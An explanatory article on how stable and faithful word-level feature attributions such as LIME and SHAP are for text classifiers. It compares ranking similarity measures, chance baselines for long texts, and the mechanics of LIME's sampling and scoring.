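# Stability and human validation of feature attributions on long and non-English text

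## What feature attributions are and what can be asked of them

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input, such as each word of a text, a score for its influence on that prediction. Ordering the parts by score produces an attribution ranking. LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for text, and their users normally see the result as coloured words or a short list of the highest-scoring words.

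Suppose a sentiment classifier labels this short restaurant review negative with a probability of 0.80: "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude, but the cake was excellent." Someone then runs LIME on the prediction twice. The table shows invented output from the two runs. A positive score supports the label "negative", a negative score counts against it, and the scores are ordered by size, ignoring sign.

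| Rank | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | rude 0.30 | cold 0.30 |
| 2 | cold 0.28 | rude 0.27 |
| 3 | excellent −0.21 | excellent −0.22 |
| 4 | but 0.05 | waiter 0.05 |
| 5 | waiter 0.04 | but 0.03 |

LIME can rank the words of a review differently from one run to the next, even when the review and the classifier stay the same. It deletes words at random, records how the prediction changes, and estimates the scores from those records. A second run with different deletions gives slightly different estimates, so words with close scores can swap ranks. Suppose the score of "rude" is larger in size than that of "cold" by 0.02 on average over many runs, and the errors of the scores are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02. "Cold" then ranks above "rude" in about one run in four. "Excellent", whose average score is 0.07 smaller in size than that of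 "cold", ranks above "cold" in fewer than one run in a hundred. A long review may have hundreds of distinct words, most of them with small scores, so it has far more pairs that can easily swap than a review with ten distinct words.

Real displays look much the same. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) shows a Yelp review with the influential words in orange and blue, next to a bar chart of the six largest scores. Such a chart doesn't show whether the words would be in the same order if the method were run again.

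### The families of methods

These methods are post hoc, meaning they are applied to a trained model and do not change it. In the notation of *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021), a text is a sequence of tokens t₁ to t_T, which are the words or pieces of words that a language model takes as input. The model computes a score f(t) for the class it predicts, and the attribution method returns one number φ(tᵢ) for each token.

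Perturbation methods change the text and run the model again. LIME fits a simple linear model, called the surrogate model, to the outputs on many masked samples, which are copies of the text with some words deleted or replaced. SHAP estimates each word's Shapley value, the average change in the output when the word is added, taken over all orders of adding the words. Occlusion removes one passage and scores it by how much the prediction changes. This is easy to follow, but it can miss important words. If either "cold" or "rude" is enough for a negative label, removing only one of them barely changes the prediction, so both get scores near zero.

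Gradient methods need access to the inside of the model. They use the slope of the output with respect to the numbers that represent each token. Integrated gradients, the most common of them in the studies discussed here, adds up these slopes along a straight path from a neutral baseline x̄ (for example, a text of "unknown" tokens) to the actual text x:

φ = (x − x̄) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

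Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every token has a share of it.

The boundaries between families of methods are conventional. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) classifies LIME as a perturbation method, while *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) puts it in a separate family because it replaces the model with a simpler one. The differences in what the methods compute matter more. Lopardo and colleagues applied several methods to one sentiment prediction. All of them gave "questionable" a high score, but only two versions based on attention weights (the weights with which a transformer model combines its tokens) ranked "popular" first. This disagreement is not instability, because the methods measure different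 quantities and each could produce the same scores on every run.

### Stable, faithful, plausible

Stability is how well attributions agree when something that shouldn't matter changes. Faithfulness is how well an attribution reflects what the model used. Plausibility is how well it matches the reasons people would give. An attribution can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

The clearest case is a procedure that always gives the first word of a text the highest score, the second word the next highest, and so on. It produces the same ranking in every run and for every model, so it is perfectly stable, but the ranking contains no information about the prediction.

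*A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI* (Mersha, Yigezu et al., 2025) compares five explanation methods on film reviews and tweets. Attention weights came first in both "robustness" and "consistency", with a consistency score of 0.9999 for every model. But on film reviews with the largest model, they scored 0.07 out of 1 for agreement with human annotators and close to zero for telling the two classes apart. The high scores are somewhat suspect because of how the metrics are defined. The consistency metric measures whether differences in attention between two models correlate with differences in their explanations, so a near-perfect score is almost guaranteed when the explanations are the attention weights themselves. The robustness metric averages absolute changes in score, which favours methods whose scores are small to begin with, as attention weights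 on a long review are.

The distinction between faithfulness and plausibility is easier to miss because people tend to mistake a convincing explanation for a correct one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticize many researchers for conflating the two, which they consider dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that looks reasonable but does not reflect how the model reached its output. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that setting.

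Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would still be random. Better user performance therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Human approval doesn't prove it either, because people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation.

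The reverse case, a faithful attribution that looks wrong, is often the useful one. If a classifier has learned to treat a director's name as a sign of a good film, a faithful attribution ranks that name first, though few people would accept it as a reason to call the film good. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) notes that implausible attributions usually accompany biased predictions or failures to generalise, so they help to identify models that are right for the wrong reasons.

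Researchers mostly test faithfulness by erasure, which means deleting the words with the highest scores and watching how the output changes. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, deleted tokens in order of their scores until the predicted label changed. For a film review classifier built on the language model BERT, this took 10% of the tokens with a sampling version of SHAP, 39% with integrated gradients and 58% with random scores. SHAP was therefore more faithful than integrated gradients on this test, even though its random sampling makes its scores vary between runs, while integrated gradients gives the same scores each time.

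This evidence has limits. A text with a tenth of its words missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the label may change for that reason alone. A method that scores words by removing them also has an advantage in a test that removes words. When the same researchers replaced the trained final layers with random ones, the attribution methods still beat random scores, which suggests that part of the apparent faithfulness is unrelated to what the model learned for its task. Jacovi and Goldberg would not expect any method to pass such tests outright. They want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, so that a method may be faithful enough for one task or group of inputs but not for another.

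### Three meanings of "stability"

Studies use the word "stability" for at least three different comparisons, and a figure from one says little about the others.

Rerun stability is how closely attributions for the same text and model agree when the random seed changes, as in the restaurant review. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026), which applies LIME to images of documents, calls this "consistency". In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues ran SHAP ten times on each text and called the agreement "overlap". Methods without a random step are always stable in this sense, because they give the same attributions on every run.

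Input stability is how closely a text's attributions match those of a slightly reworded version with the same prediction. Burger, Chen and Le give a medical example in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023). A patient mentions joint pain and describes a skin rash that "gets worse" in winter. When the researchers changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently", the classifier still predicted peptic ulcers, but "joint" fell from third to eleventh in LIME's ranking.

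Retraining stability is agreement between attributions from models whose training differs only in the random seed. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 copies of a classifier for each of their English and French datasets and explained them with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method is deterministic, so its rerun stability is perfect, but its attributions still differed between copies. Studies of retraining stability differ in what they vary. Loncour and colleagues started each copy from the same pretrained language model and varied the order of the training texts, the starting weights of the final layer and the random switching-off of neurons during training. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) makes a much deeper change by comparing ten BERT models that differ from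 the start of pretraining.

| Kind | What stays the same | What changes | Names in the studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun stability | Text and model | Random seed of the attribution method | "Consistency" (*When Superpixels Fail on Documents*), "overlap" (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues) |
| Input stability | Model and predicted label | Wording of the text | "Stability" (Burger and colleagues), "robustness" (Mersha and colleagues) |
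| Retraining stability | Text, training data and settings | Random seed of the training | "Sensitivity to the training randomness" (Loncour and colleagues), "robustness" (Zafar, Donini and colleagues) |

Some tests don't fit into a single row. Burger and colleagues measured what they call the "inherent instability" of LIME by varying the number of masked samples rather than only the seed, so their result mixes chance with the effect of sample size.

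### When a ranking ought to change

Rerun variation comes from the attribution method, because nothing else has changed. The other two kinds are harder to interpret.

Suppose someone replaces "rude" in the restaurant review with "brusque". The label is still negative, but "brusque" may have appeared so rarely in the training data that it barely affects the classifier's output, and "cold" now contributes most to the prediction. A faithful attribution must then rank "cold" first. Burger and colleagues accept this point. They criticise earlier work for changing the most influential words, which naturally changes the explanation, and their own procedure leaves those words unchanged. Their medical example is therefore more troubling, but it does not prove that the attributions are unfaithful. A transformer computes its representation of each word from the surrounding words, so even a small substitution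 elsewhere can change how the model uses "joint".

Tests of input stability rely on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the prediction assumption, that on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. If this holds, a method that gives different attributions for similar inputs and outputs is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg present this as an assumption that researchers already use, and leave its merits for later debate.

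Zaman and Belinkov based a measure of faithfulness on this assumption. They treated an English sentence and its translation as similar inputs to a multilingual model, matched the words across the two languages, and measured how well the attribution scores agreed. Agreement was lower for languages in which the model performed worse on the task (the correlation between agreement and performance was 0.83). The attribution methods may be less faithful in those languages. But it is at least as likely that the model processes a Swahili sentence differently from its English counterpart, in which case faithful attributions would also differ.

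Retraining raises the same difficulty. Zafar, Donini and colleagues suggest that redundancy in the text is one cause of disagreement between models. A favourable review contains several words of praise, any of which would support the label, so one copy of the classifier may use "superb" and another "moving". Faithful attributions for the two copies will then differ. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) goes further and claims that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features carry overlapping information. Its evidence from language models is limited. Across five trainings of a small BERT variant, 14.5% of neighbouring word pairs had an unstable order, but the scores were attention weights, and the paper treats the result as preliminary.

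In an experiment by Loncour and colleagues, by contrast, the variation in attributions is more likely to come from the form of the explanation than from a real difference in what the models learned. They trained classifiers to separate sentences containing the name "John" from sentences without it. There was only one fact to learn, and all the models they compared did this perfectly. Attributions still varied more between copies for the sentences without "John" than for those with it. The reason for the "without" label was a missing word, and the method can only score words that are present.

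### Which systems the evidence covers

Most of the evidence comes from BERT-type classifiers, which read a whole text and output one label, and most of it predates 2025. Zafar, Donini and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each, and Burger and colleagues used three of the same four. The term "LLMs" in two of the titles can mislead on this point. Loncour and colleagues tested RoBERTa and its French relative CamemBERT, and Mersha and colleagues tested models ranging from TinyBERT, with 14.5 million parameters, to a version of DeBERTa with 1.5 billion. "Long" is also relative, since the longer of the two real-world datasets in Loncour and colleagues' study consists of press articles that average 339 tokens.

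Researchers now apply the same methods to large language models that generate text, where the task is less well defined. A classifier makes one prediction to explain, while a generative model makes one for every token it writes, each with its own attribution. Sarti and colleagues add that several continuations may be equally good ("PC" or "computer"), and that a single score cannot separate a word's effect on grammar from its effect on meaning. They therefore find the output words that depend on earlier context and attribute only those.

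How far the older results apply to large models depends on the kind of stability. LIME and SHAP need only a model's outputs, and their random sampling works the same way for any model, so there is good reason to expect their attributions to vary between reruns on large models too. The retraining results are harder to extend, because nobody is likely to train 200 copies of a large language model, as Loncour and colleagues did with a small classifier.

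## How the stability of a ranking is measured

A stability test produces two or more attributions that ought to agree. Researchers usually measure the agreement between every pair and average the results. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, explained each text with five random seeds, which gives ten pairs. For each pair, they computed a rank correlation and counted the words that both runs placed in the top five or top ten, then averaged each measure over the pairs. Other studies use other measures, and the same two attributions can look nearly identical under one measure and nearly unrelated under another.

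### Comparing two rankings

Suppose an attribution method ranks five words in the order a b c d e. A second run swaps the first two words (b a c d e), and a third swaps only the last two (a b c e d). A user who looks only at the top word would notice the first swap but miss the second.

Top-k overlap is the simplest measure. If A_k is the set of the k highest words in ranking A, the overlap is |A_k ∩ B_k|, often divided by k to give a share. The Jaccard index divides the shared words by all the words in either set:

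J = |A_k ∩ B_k| / |A_k ∪ B_k|

Two top-five lists that share three words have an overlap of 0.6 and a Jaccard index of 3/7, or 0.43, so figures from the two measures are not comparable. Neither measure reflects the order of words within the top k or how far a word falls below it, so a drop from the top five to rank 6 counts the same as a drop to rank 160.

Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau use the whole ranking:

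ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of words and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of word i. C counts the pairs of words that both rankings put in the same order, and D counts the pairs in opposite order. Both measures run from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one. They give a swap at the bottom the same weight as a swap at the top, and they do not use the scores behind the ranks. They also require both lists to contain the same words. Burger and colleagues point out in their 2023 study of LIME that replacing a word in the text breaks this requirement. Charts that show only six words per run also fail to meet it.

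The L_p distance compares the scores themselves:

‖φ − φ′‖ₚ = (Σ |φᵢ − φ′ᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 2 this is the ordinary straight-line distance, and the mean squared error is its square divided by n. These measures detect changes of sign, which a ranking by absolute value can miss because a word that goes from 0.21 to −0.21 can keep its rank. But they don't measure order. In the restaurant review of the previous section, two pairs of words changed places between the runs, yet the mean squared error is only 0.0004. Errors are also small when the scores themselves are small. For SHAP with 25 masked samples on restaurant reviews, Yang and colleagues report a mean squared error that rounds to 0.00, although the rankings were almost uncorrelated, with a rho of 0.04.

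Rank-biased overlap (RBO), which William Webber, Alistair Moffat and Justin Zobel proposed in 2010, gives more weight to the top of the list. It computes the overlap at every depth d and adds the results with weights that shrink as d grows:

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) · |A_d ∩ B_d| / d

The parameter p lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the p of the L_p distance. At p = 0.9, the first five depths have weights proportional to 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and 0.656, which add up to 4.095. Dividing the weighted sum of overlaps by this total gives identical five-word lists a score of 1. If a and b swap, the overlap is zero at depth 1 and complete from depth 2 on, so RBO is 3.095/4.095, or 0.76. If d and e swap, only the overlap at depth 4 changes. The lists still share three of their four words there, so the weighted sum falls by a quarter of 0.729, and RBO is 0.96.

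| Measure | First two words swapped | Last two words swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 overlap | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Top-3 overlap | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Jaccard index, all five words | 1 | 1 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| RBO, p = 0.9, normalised at depth 5 | 0.76 | 0.96 |

An RBO value is hard to interpret without knowing p and how the measure treats the end of the list. At p = 0.5, the same two swaps score 0.48 and 0.98. Burger and colleagues (2023) chose p so that 90% of the weight fell on the top five words of film reviews, and 95% on the top three or top two words of shorter texts. For the end of the list, Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, add a term that extends the agreement at the last depth to all further depths. With this term, the two swaps score 0.90 and 0.98 at p = 0.9.

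According to the 2023 study, RBO also accounts for feature weights, but those weights come only from position in the list. Swapping the words at two given positions lowers RBO by the same amount whether their scores are 0.30 and 0.28 or 0.30 and 0.05.

### What length does to the measures

If a method ranks the L words of a text at random on every run, each word in the top k of one run has a probability of k/L of appearing in the top k of another. The two lists therefore share k²/L words on average. For the top five, that is 1.25 words in a text of 20 words but only 0.125 in a text of 200, although the rankings are random in both cases. When a study compares short and long texts by raw overlap, some of the apparent loss of stability therefore comes from the lower overlap expected by chance.

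A chance baseline removes this part. One simple correction, of the kind that statisticians use for agreement between annotators, is

(observed overlap − k²/L) / (k − k²/L)

which is 0 for random rankings and 1 for identical top lists. An overlap of three out of five becomes 0.47 at 20 words and 0.59 at 200. The chance of such a result differs far more. Two random rankings share at least three of their top five in about 7% of cases at 20 words, but in only about one case in 13,000 at 200 words.

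L is the number of features that the method ranks, which are distinct words for LIME and often tokens for SHAP. If the texts vary in length, researchers should compute k²/L for each text and then average the results. With k = 5, one text of 20 words and one of 200 give an average of 0.69 words, while using their mean length of 110 gives 0.23. On a dataset of sentence pairs, Yang and colleagues report that the top five words from different runs of SHAP with 25 masked samples had an average of 0.97 words in common. For a text of 26 tokens, the chance baseline is almost the same, at 0.96.

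RBO also needs a baseline. When whole lists are compared at p = 0.9 and the total is normalised, two random rankings score on average 0.56 for five words, 0.36 for 20 words and 0.05 for 200. The 0.76 in the worked example is therefore less impressive than it looks. If a measure has no formula for its baseline, random scores can supply one. Two of the studies of stability measures include such a control: *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) and *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022).

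Rho and tau average zero for random rankings of any length, so they avoid this problem. But both measures count every word, and most words in a long text have scores near zero, in an order that is largely noise. If the top ten words in a 200-word text keep the same ranks on both runs and the other 190 fall in random order, the expected rho is only 0.14. If instead the words at ranks 1 to 10 swap places with those at ranks 11 to 20 and the rest stay put, rho is 0.998, even though the two top tens have no word in common. Tau behaves similarly, since only 45 of the 19,900 pairs of words lie within the top ten.

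A fall in rho as text gets longer is therefore weak evidence that the important words have become less stable. Yang and colleagues plot stability against length using rho, so an unknown part of the decline they show may come from words no user would look at.

The mean squared error has the opposite fault, because words with scores near zero pull the average down. If two words each change their score by 0.3 and nothing else changes, the error is 0.009 in a text of 20 words and 0.0009 in one of 200. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) counters this by weighting each feature's change in score by the inverse of its original rank. With 20 features, the top five then carry 63.5% of the weight, compared with 25% under equal weights. In a text of 200 words, the same formula would give the top five 39%, compared with 2.5% under equal weights.

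Văduva and colleagues tested their method on business records rather than text. For one model of staff turnover, the same explanations had a stability of 0.81 with the rank weights and 0.65 with equal weights. The difference between the two scores across all their models was significant, which they take as evidence that rank weighting is superior. But the test shows only that the weights affect the score, not which ranks a user should care about.

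### Measures made for explanations

The measures so far would work for any two lists. Several research groups have designed others around the way attribution methods operate.

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, run LIME several times on one prediction and compute two indices, each from 0 to 100. The variables stability index is the number of features that two runs both selected, divided by the number each was allowed to select, averaged over all pairs of runs. This is the same as top-k overlap, so it also needs to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. In their example on loan applications, LIME selected 7 of 20 features, so random selection would score 35 on average.

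The coefficients stability index measures how consistent each feature's score is across repeated runs of LIME. The scores are the coefficients of LIME's surrogate model, which is normally a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. Each coefficient has an approximate 95% confidence interval. For each feature, we calculate the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, and the index is the average of these shares over all features. A low value means that a feature's score on one run does not reliably predict its score on the next.

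A high value is harder to interpret because the criterion is lenient. Two independent intervals of equal width around the same true value fail to overlap in only about 0.6% of cases. Wide intervals overlap more easily than narrow ones, so a poorly estimated surrogate model can receive a better index than a precise one. The index is also calculated one word at a time, so it does not show whether two words have changed places in the ranking. Visani and colleagues developed both indices on tabular data but consider them valid for text if the surrogate is a ridge regression.

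The k-stability of Conti and colleagues addresses the order directly. They run a method 50 times on the same input and estimate the distribution of each feature's score. They then measure how far the distributions of neighbouring features in the ranking are apart:

d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. For normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by Δ, it is (2Φ(z) − 1)/Φ(z), where z = Δ/(2σ) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The method is k-stable if k is the largest number for which every neighbouring pair in the top k of the ranking is at least a chosen distance apart.

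In the restaurant review, "rude" was ahead of "cold" by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, which gives a distance of 0.55. The distance between "cold" and "excellent" is 0.96. With a threshold of 0.9, the ranking fails at the first pair, even though "rude" and "cold" together reliably outrank everything else. This gives k = 1, the lowest possible value because a single word has no neighbour to compare it with.

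When Conti and colleagues added more features to artificial data while keeping the true importances between 0 and 0.4, k-stability fell because more features in the same range lie closer together. They also found that, on four real tabular datasets, features at the bottom of the ranking were less separable than those at the top. Neither result comes from text, but the reasoning applies to a long document with hundreds of small scores. The practical obstacle is compute, since measuring stability takes 50 runs of a method that already needs thousands of model calls.

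Input stability needs something more, because the size of the change in the text also matters. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the attribution by the change in the input and take the worst case among inputs x′ close to x:

L̂(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ / ‖x − x′‖₂

A high local Lipschitz estimate means low stability. The estimate has no ideal value, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use it only to compare methods. They also doubt that every attribution should be stable when the model itself is not. Someone debugging a model probably wants to see the unstable influences, while someone using the model to learn about the world needs an explanation that leaves them out.

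The denominator is hard to define for text because the distance between "gets" and "becomes" depends on which numerical representation of words the researcher picks. An added word also shifts all later positions, so the two attributions no longer line up. For discrete data, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest taking the neighbours from the test set. That can work for records with a few categories, but a test set rarely contains two long documents that are nearly identical.

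*Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (2021) nevertheless applies the estimate to 35 clinical notes, with 15 altered versions of each. The estimates were higher for BigBird, a transformer for long texts, than for any of the traditional models. Part of that gap could come from scale, because doubling every attribution score doubles the estimate without changing the ranking.

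Agarwal and colleagues remove the dependence on scale by using percentage changes. Their relative input stability is

RIS = max ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′) / x‖, ε)

where the divisions inside the norms are element by element and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Higher values again mean less stability. Two variants replace the change in the input with a change in the model. Relative representation stability uses the change in an internal layer, and relative output stability uses the change in the output scores before the model turns them into a label. The variants respond to the difficulty with rewording that the previous section described, because they measure whether the model's behaviour moved along with its explanation.

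The numerator is unsuited to long texts. A filler word whose score goes from 0.001 to 0.011 has changed by 1,000%, while "rude" going from 0.30 to 0.15 has changed by 50%. The result depends almost entirely on words with no real influence, and it is undefined if a word scores zero. The tests by Agarwal and colleagues on credit, bail and income records, which have far fewer features than a document, don't expose this weakness. A study of text would need to set a minimum for φ(x) or restrict the measure to the most influential words.

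### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Burger and colleagues (2024) tested how much the measured stability of an explanation depends on the similarity measure. They attacked LIME's explanations of a small BERT-type classifier by replacing words one at a time, trying to make the new explanation less similar to the original without changing the predicted label. An attack succeeded when the similarity fell below a threshold. They tested nine measures at four thresholds, with 50 attacks per combination on each of two datasets. The table gives the success rates for a threshold of 50%. "Weighted" measures multiply each word's contribution by its original LIME score.

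| Measure that guided the attack | Tweets (11 words on average) | Symptom descriptions (29 words on average) |
|---|---|---|
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 40% | 24% |
| RBO, p = 0.7 | 29% | 20% |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 7% | 8% |
| Jaccard | 88% | 98% |
| Weighted Jaccard | 0% | 2% |
| "Kendall's tau" | 100% | 100% |
| Weighted "Kendall's tau" | 74% | 72% |
| Spearman's footrule | 83% | 92% |
| Weighted footrule | 43% | 60% |

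Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each word has moved. LIME appears very fragile in the Jaccard row and almost immune in the weighted Jaccard row, but the rows cover different explanations because each measure also guided its own search for replacements. The study compares four measures on the same pair of explanations in one example, where the attack changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked" in a patient's text that mentions heartburn. The similarity of the two explanations was 0.90 by the weighted Jaccard index, 0.75 by RBO with p = 0.5, 0.50 by the footrule and 0.10 by "Kendall's tau".

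The name is in quotation marks because the formula the study prints for it is not Kendall's tau. The formula counts the positions at which the two lists have different words. If the top word of a five-word list drops to the bottom and the others move up, no position matches and the similarity is zero, although six of the ten pairs keep their order. If the code follows the printed formula, the study's conclusion that Kendall's tau is too sensitive for this purpose applies to position matching, and the study contains no evidence about tau itself.

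Burger and colleagues' explanation for the low success rates with RBO at p = 0.9 is also doubtful. They attribute the low rates to the need for a large drop among the top few words, yet by their own account a p close to 1 spreads the weight down the list. A more likely cause is that short lists of nearly the same words must overlap heavily at large depths, whatever their order. In a list of 11 words, the added end term alone gives 31% of the weight to the overlap between the full lists.

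A threshold of 50% therefore means different things under different measures. For a randomised method such as LIME, an evaluation should first measure how much the ranking changes when the method is rerun on the unchanged text, using the same measure, and count only the loss beyond that. Burger and colleagues set their thresholds at 60% and below partly because LIME's own variation can lower the similarity to about 70%. Their results do not cover long texts such as film reviews, which they left out because generating the examples would have taken about 125 days on one graphics processor.

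### Choosing a measure

For long texts, top-k overlap reported with its chance baseline is the safest single measure, as long as k does not exceed the number of words with clearly non-zero scores. It matches what users see, and changes in the order of the hundreds of lower-ranked words do not affect it.

| Question | Suitable measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Will the same words appear at the top next time? | Top-k overlap or Jaccard index | k and the chance level for the text's length |
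| Will they appear in a similar order, with the first ranks counting most? | RBO | p, depth, treatment of the end of the list, and the chance level |
| Is the order of all words reproducible? | Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau | The share of words with scores near zero |
| Are the scores reproducible? | L_p distance or mean squared error | The typical size of the scores |
| How far down the list is the order reliable? | k-stability | The threshold and the number of runs |
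| Does rewording change the attribution more than it changes the model's behaviour? | Relative representation or output stability | The minimum score used in the division, and rerun stability on the unchanged text |

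## How LIME ranks words and why its rankings vary

Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in 2016. It is local because it explains one prediction at a time, and model-agnostic because it needs only a model's outputs.

### From text to ranking

LIME starts by listing the distinct words of the text. By default, its code splits the text at every character that is not a letter, digit or underscore, which causes problems in some scripts. It treats capitalized and lowercase forms as different words, so the restaurant review "The soup was cold and the waiter was rude, but the cake was excellent" has 11 distinct words, including both "The" and "the".

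For each masked sample, LIME draws a number s uniformly at random from 1 to L, the number of distinct words. It then picks s of these words at random and deletes all their occurrences. If it picks "was", "the" and "rude", the review becomes "The soup cold and waiter, but cake excellent", with some extra spaces. The classifier then computes a probability for the original text and for 4,999 masked samples.

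Samples close to the original text count for more. LIME represents each sample as a list of L ones and zeros, where 1 means that the word is still there, and computes the cosine distance between this list and the all-ones list of the original. For a sample that has lost s words, the distance is 1 − √(1 − s/L), and the weight is

π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/L))² / (2ν²))

where ν is the kernel width. As Mardaoui and Garreau point out, the weight depends only on the share of words deleted, whichever words they are. The default width is 25 in the code, which corresponds to ν = 0.25 because the code multiplies distances by 100. A sample that has lost a tenth of the words then has a weight of 0.98. The weight is 0.50 if half the words are missing and 0.02 if nine tenths are.

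Because every value of s is equally likely, masked samples lose about half of the distinct words on average. Weighting the samples lowers this average, but for a long text it is still about 30%. The "local" neighbourhood therefore includes many texts that differ substantially from the original.

LIME next fits its surrogate model, a ridge regression. It looks for the scores β that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼ zᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

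Here yᵢ is the classifier's probability for sample i, and zᵢⱼ is 1 if the sample contains word j and 0 otherwise. The last term shrinks the scores towards zero. Mardaoui and Garreau treat it as negligible for texts with a few dozen distinct words, because the first term grows with the number of samples. With 5,000 samples, the shrinkage is also well under 1% for texts of a few hundred words and nearly the same for every word, so it hardly affects the ranking.

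Finally, LIME selects the words to display. According to its documentation, the selection rule depends on how many words the user requests. For up to six words, LIME adds them to the regression one at a time (forward selection). For more than six, it fits the regression on all words and keeps those with the largest scores. It then refits the regression on the selected words alone. Samples missing one word are more likely to be missing others, so the scores of the selected words include part of the effect of the words left out. A chart of six words may therefore differ from the first six words in a chart of ten.

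| Setting in the lime package | Default |
|---|---|
| Number of samples | 5,000, including the original text |
| Kernel width | 25 (ν = 0.25) |
| Number of words displayed | 10 |
| Selection rule | Forward selection up to 6 words, largest scores above that |
| Surrogate model | Ridge regression |
| Repeated words | One score for all occurrences |
| Random seed | None |

By default, LIME gives all occurrences of a word a single score, which suits older classifiers that only count words. The documentation recommends scoring each position separately if the classifier uses word order, as BERT-type models do. With this setting, LIME replaces deleted words with a placeholder, "UNKWORDZ", and a long text has many more features to rank because each occurrence is a separate feature.

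LIME draws new samples on every run unless the user fixes the seed. Fixing the seed gives the same ranking each time, but that ranking is only one of those LIME could have produced for the text.

### What the scores measure

The LIME package includes an introduction that explains how to read the scores, using a classifier that separates newsgroup posts on atheism from posts on Christianity. The classifier predicts "atheism" for one post with a probability of 0.57, and LIME gives the words "Host" and "NNTP" scores of 0.14 and 0.12 for that label. Deleting both words should therefore lower the probability to about 0.31.

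This reading works only if the words' effects roughly add up. Mardaoui and Garreau test LIME on an artificial model where they don't. The model outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything", and 0 otherwise. In a review that contains all three words, deleting any one of them leaves the output at 1. LIME still gives all three a clearly positive score because its samples often delete several of them at once. For a long text and the default kernel width, their formulas give "food" a score about 0.57 higher than a word the model ignores, and "about" and "everything" scores about 0.20 higher.

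LIME thus identifies the words that matter where occlusion would find nothing. Its score for "food" is closer to the word's average effect over many incomplete versions of the review than to the drop in output from deleting "food" from the full review, which is zero. Mardaoui and Garreau show that when the kernel is very wide, a word's score is roughly the average output over samples that contain the word, minus the typical average for the other words.

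With a very narrow kernel, LIME would rely on samples that have lost only a few words, and all three scores would approach zero. The kernel width therefore affects what LIME measures. In one experiment by Mardaoui and Garreau, the word "came" had a negative score at a width of ν = 0.1 and a positive one above ν = 0.2; the default is 0.25. They know of no principled way to choose the width. The width stays the same between reruns, so it doesn't cause them to vary, but two users with different widths may see different rankings no matter how many samples they draw.

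### Why runs differ and what length changes

Each LIME run fits its regression to a different set of masked samples, so the word scores vary slightly between runs, even though the classifier normally gives the same probability for the same sample. If that probability were exactly a sum of contributions from the words present, the regression would recover those contributions from any large enough set of samples, and the scores would be almost identical. Real classifiers' probabilities are not such sums, so no set of word scores fits them exactly, and the best fit depends on which samples were drawn.

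The size of these departures, called residuals, determines how much the scores vary. A simplified calculation gives a rough idea. Assume that each word is present in half the samples, independently of the others, and that all samples have equal weight. If the residuals have a standard deviation of σ and there are n samples, the standard error of a score, meaning its typical variation between runs, is about

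2σ / √n

With σ = 0.1 and n = 5,000, this error is 0.003. LIME's actual sampling and weights raise it to about 0.004, which makes little difference to what follows. The invented scores for the restaurant review in the first section had an error of 0.02, which is what 100 samples would give at this σ.

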